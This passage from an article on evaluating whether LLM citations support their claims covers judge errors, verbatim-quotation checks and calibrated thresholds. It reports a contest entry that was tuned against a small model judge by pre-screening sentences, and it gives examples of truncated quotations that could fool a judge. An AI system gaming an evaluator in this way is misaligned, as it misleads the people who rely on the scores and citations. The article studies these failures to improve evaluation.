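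The judge could rate support only when a model answered, so high ratings don't account for refusals. With corrected quotations, the models declined to answer 41.7% of the ambiguous questions, compared with 0.2% when they only had a prompt.

### Where judges go wrong

**Partial support.** Judges in the TREC track disagreed most about partial support, and the score for a partly supported statement depends on an arbitrary rule. Suppose a system writes "The bridge closed in 1974 for repairs to its cables and reopened in 1976" and cites a sentence about the repairs that supports everything except the mention of cables. The statement gets 0 if only full support counts and 0.5 under the TREC weights. If the judge first splits it into three claims (the closure in 1974, the repairs to the cables, the reopening in 1976), it gets 0.67 because two of the three are supported.

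Splitting gives the reader the most useful result because it shows which detail lacks support, but the split can go wrong. In Jeong's first attempt, about 11% of the extracted claims were only fragments of references, so the judge had no claim to assess and rejected the citations.

A judge who already believes a statement may accept a passage that doesn't support it. In one TREC example, a sentence named a singer whom Taylor Swift dated after a breakup, but the cited passage did not mention him. The human assessor marked the sentence as fully supported, while GPT-4o correctly found no support. Thakur and colleagues suspect that assessors sometimes relied on memory.

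Models could make the same mistake. Changing a fact in the passage would test for this, because a judge that relies on the passage should then reject the statement.

A judge given too little text may not know what a word like "it" refers to. The same problem affects statements, because ALCE-style automatic scoring checks each one separately. Xu and colleagues give the example "It establishes the concept of inertia", which makes little sense alone.

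Judges overlook more when they have more text to read. TREC passages were typically only 500 to 1,000 characters long, but assessors still missed support in the middle or at the end. GPT-4o sometimes missed the end of the statement instead, and then rated the statement as fully supported too easily.

Jeong's judges read only the title and abstract of each paper, so they could have missed support in the body. That doesn't seem to explain the poor results, because a judge that read the full text for 149 citations still found no support for 16.1% of them.

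If developers know which judge will score their system, they can build it to write answers the judge accepts. *UTS at CheckThat! 2026* (Galat and Rizoiu, 2026) describes an entry in a contest to generate fact-checking articles. The contest used Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, to decide whether each cited sentence had support.

Their system copied the first usable sentence from each source and put "According to" and the website's name in front of it. It also ran the contest's judge on each sentence in advance, with the same prompt, and tried the next sentence if the judge rejected one. On 3,372 validation articles, the added words raised citation precision and recall by about 0.035. Choosing sentences with the judge raised them by about 0.031 when used alone.

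Sentences chosen for their relevance to the claim scored lower than the first usable sentence. The score therefore gave the developers a reason to choose quotations that pass the judge instead of quotations that help a reader check the claim.

The entry came second of 11, but its citation precision and recall were only 0.299. Its cited sentences came directly from the sources, so most of the judge's rejections were probably errors. Galat and Rizoiu suspect that the winner, which scored 0.671, left out citations that the judge would reject, though they haven't tested this.

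A larger judge would be harder to exploit, but a developer could still optimise against it. Keeping the judge or its prompt secret would help, as would having people read a sample of the winning system's citations.

### Checking the quotation before the support

A program can check some things without judgement, such as whether a quotation occurs in its source. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) combine this check with a support judge. They gave 14 models 222 questions about heart disease and diabetes, along with sections from medical guidelines, and asked for a verbatim quotation after every clinical claim.

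Each claim goes through three checks. A program first looks for a citation, then searches for the quotation in the cited section, ignoring small differences in formatting and allowing an ellipsis in the middle. Finally, a model judge reads the question, the claim and the quotation, and decides how much of the claim the quotation supports. The table gives the share of all claims left after the last two checks:

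| Model | Verbatim quotation | At least partial support | Full support | Full support after a search for better quotations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 96.5% | 96.1% | 60.3% | 92.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 97.7% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9% | 97.3% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 56.5% | 47.0% | 24.9% | 38.6% |

Separating the checks shows a developer what to fix. Claude Haiku 4.5 often failed to provide a usable quotation. Claude Opus 5 quoted accurately, but its quotations usually left out some detail of the claim. If partial support counted, Opus 5 would rank slightly above GPT-5.4 mini instead of far below it.

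For the last column, Zhang and colleagues searched the sections each model had read for quotations that fully supported the remaining claims. For Claude Opus 5, this raised the share of fully supported claims from 37.1% to 85.1%. Most of its claims therefore had support in the guidelines, but for many of them the model had quoted too little or the wrong part. A judge who read the whole section would probably have accepted most of the claims and missed that a clinician who reads only the quotations would not find full support for many of them.

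The search also shows when a better passage was available, which is part of what a support judge normally misses. It does this only for claims that failed, so it wouldn't flag the film script about inertia.

A verbatim quotation can still mislead a judge. If the source says "The council did not approve the toll in 1988", a system could quote only "approve the toll in 1988", and a judge who saw nothing else might accept it as support for the claim that the council approved the toll. Replacing "not" with an ellipsis would be worse, because the quotation would then read "The council did ... approve the toll in 1988". Showing the judge the full sentence around each quotation would prevent both errors.

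Goo and colleagues use human labels to control how many bad citations a judge misses. They collect citations that people have labelled unsupported and sort them by the score the judge gives them, from lowest to highest. With n such citations and a tolerated miss rate of α, the threshold is the score at position k, where:

k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

With 99 unsupported citations and a tolerated miss rate of 10%, k is 90. The system flags every new citation that scores no higher than the 90th one on the list. It then has at least a 90% chance of catching an unsupported citation, provided new unsupported citations resemble those on the list. If the new ones are harder to recognise, someone has to label new examples and set the threshold again. The rule also doesn't limit false alarms, so a poor judge would catch the unsupported citations by flagging many supported ones too.

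Before flagging a citation, their system ranks the other retrieved passages by shared words and has the judge check the best match. If the judge accepts that passage, the system cites it instead and keeps the statement.

Benchmarks that have gold evidence can use it to reduce the judge's work. A program can accept any citation that contains a complete reference people have checked for sufficiency, and send only the others to a judge. For the bridge, the program would accept the sentence about the repairs, and the judge would decide about "It reopened in 1976." and the toll. The gold evidence can also be used to test the judge, which should accept the complete references and reject them after a program removes the words "two years later".
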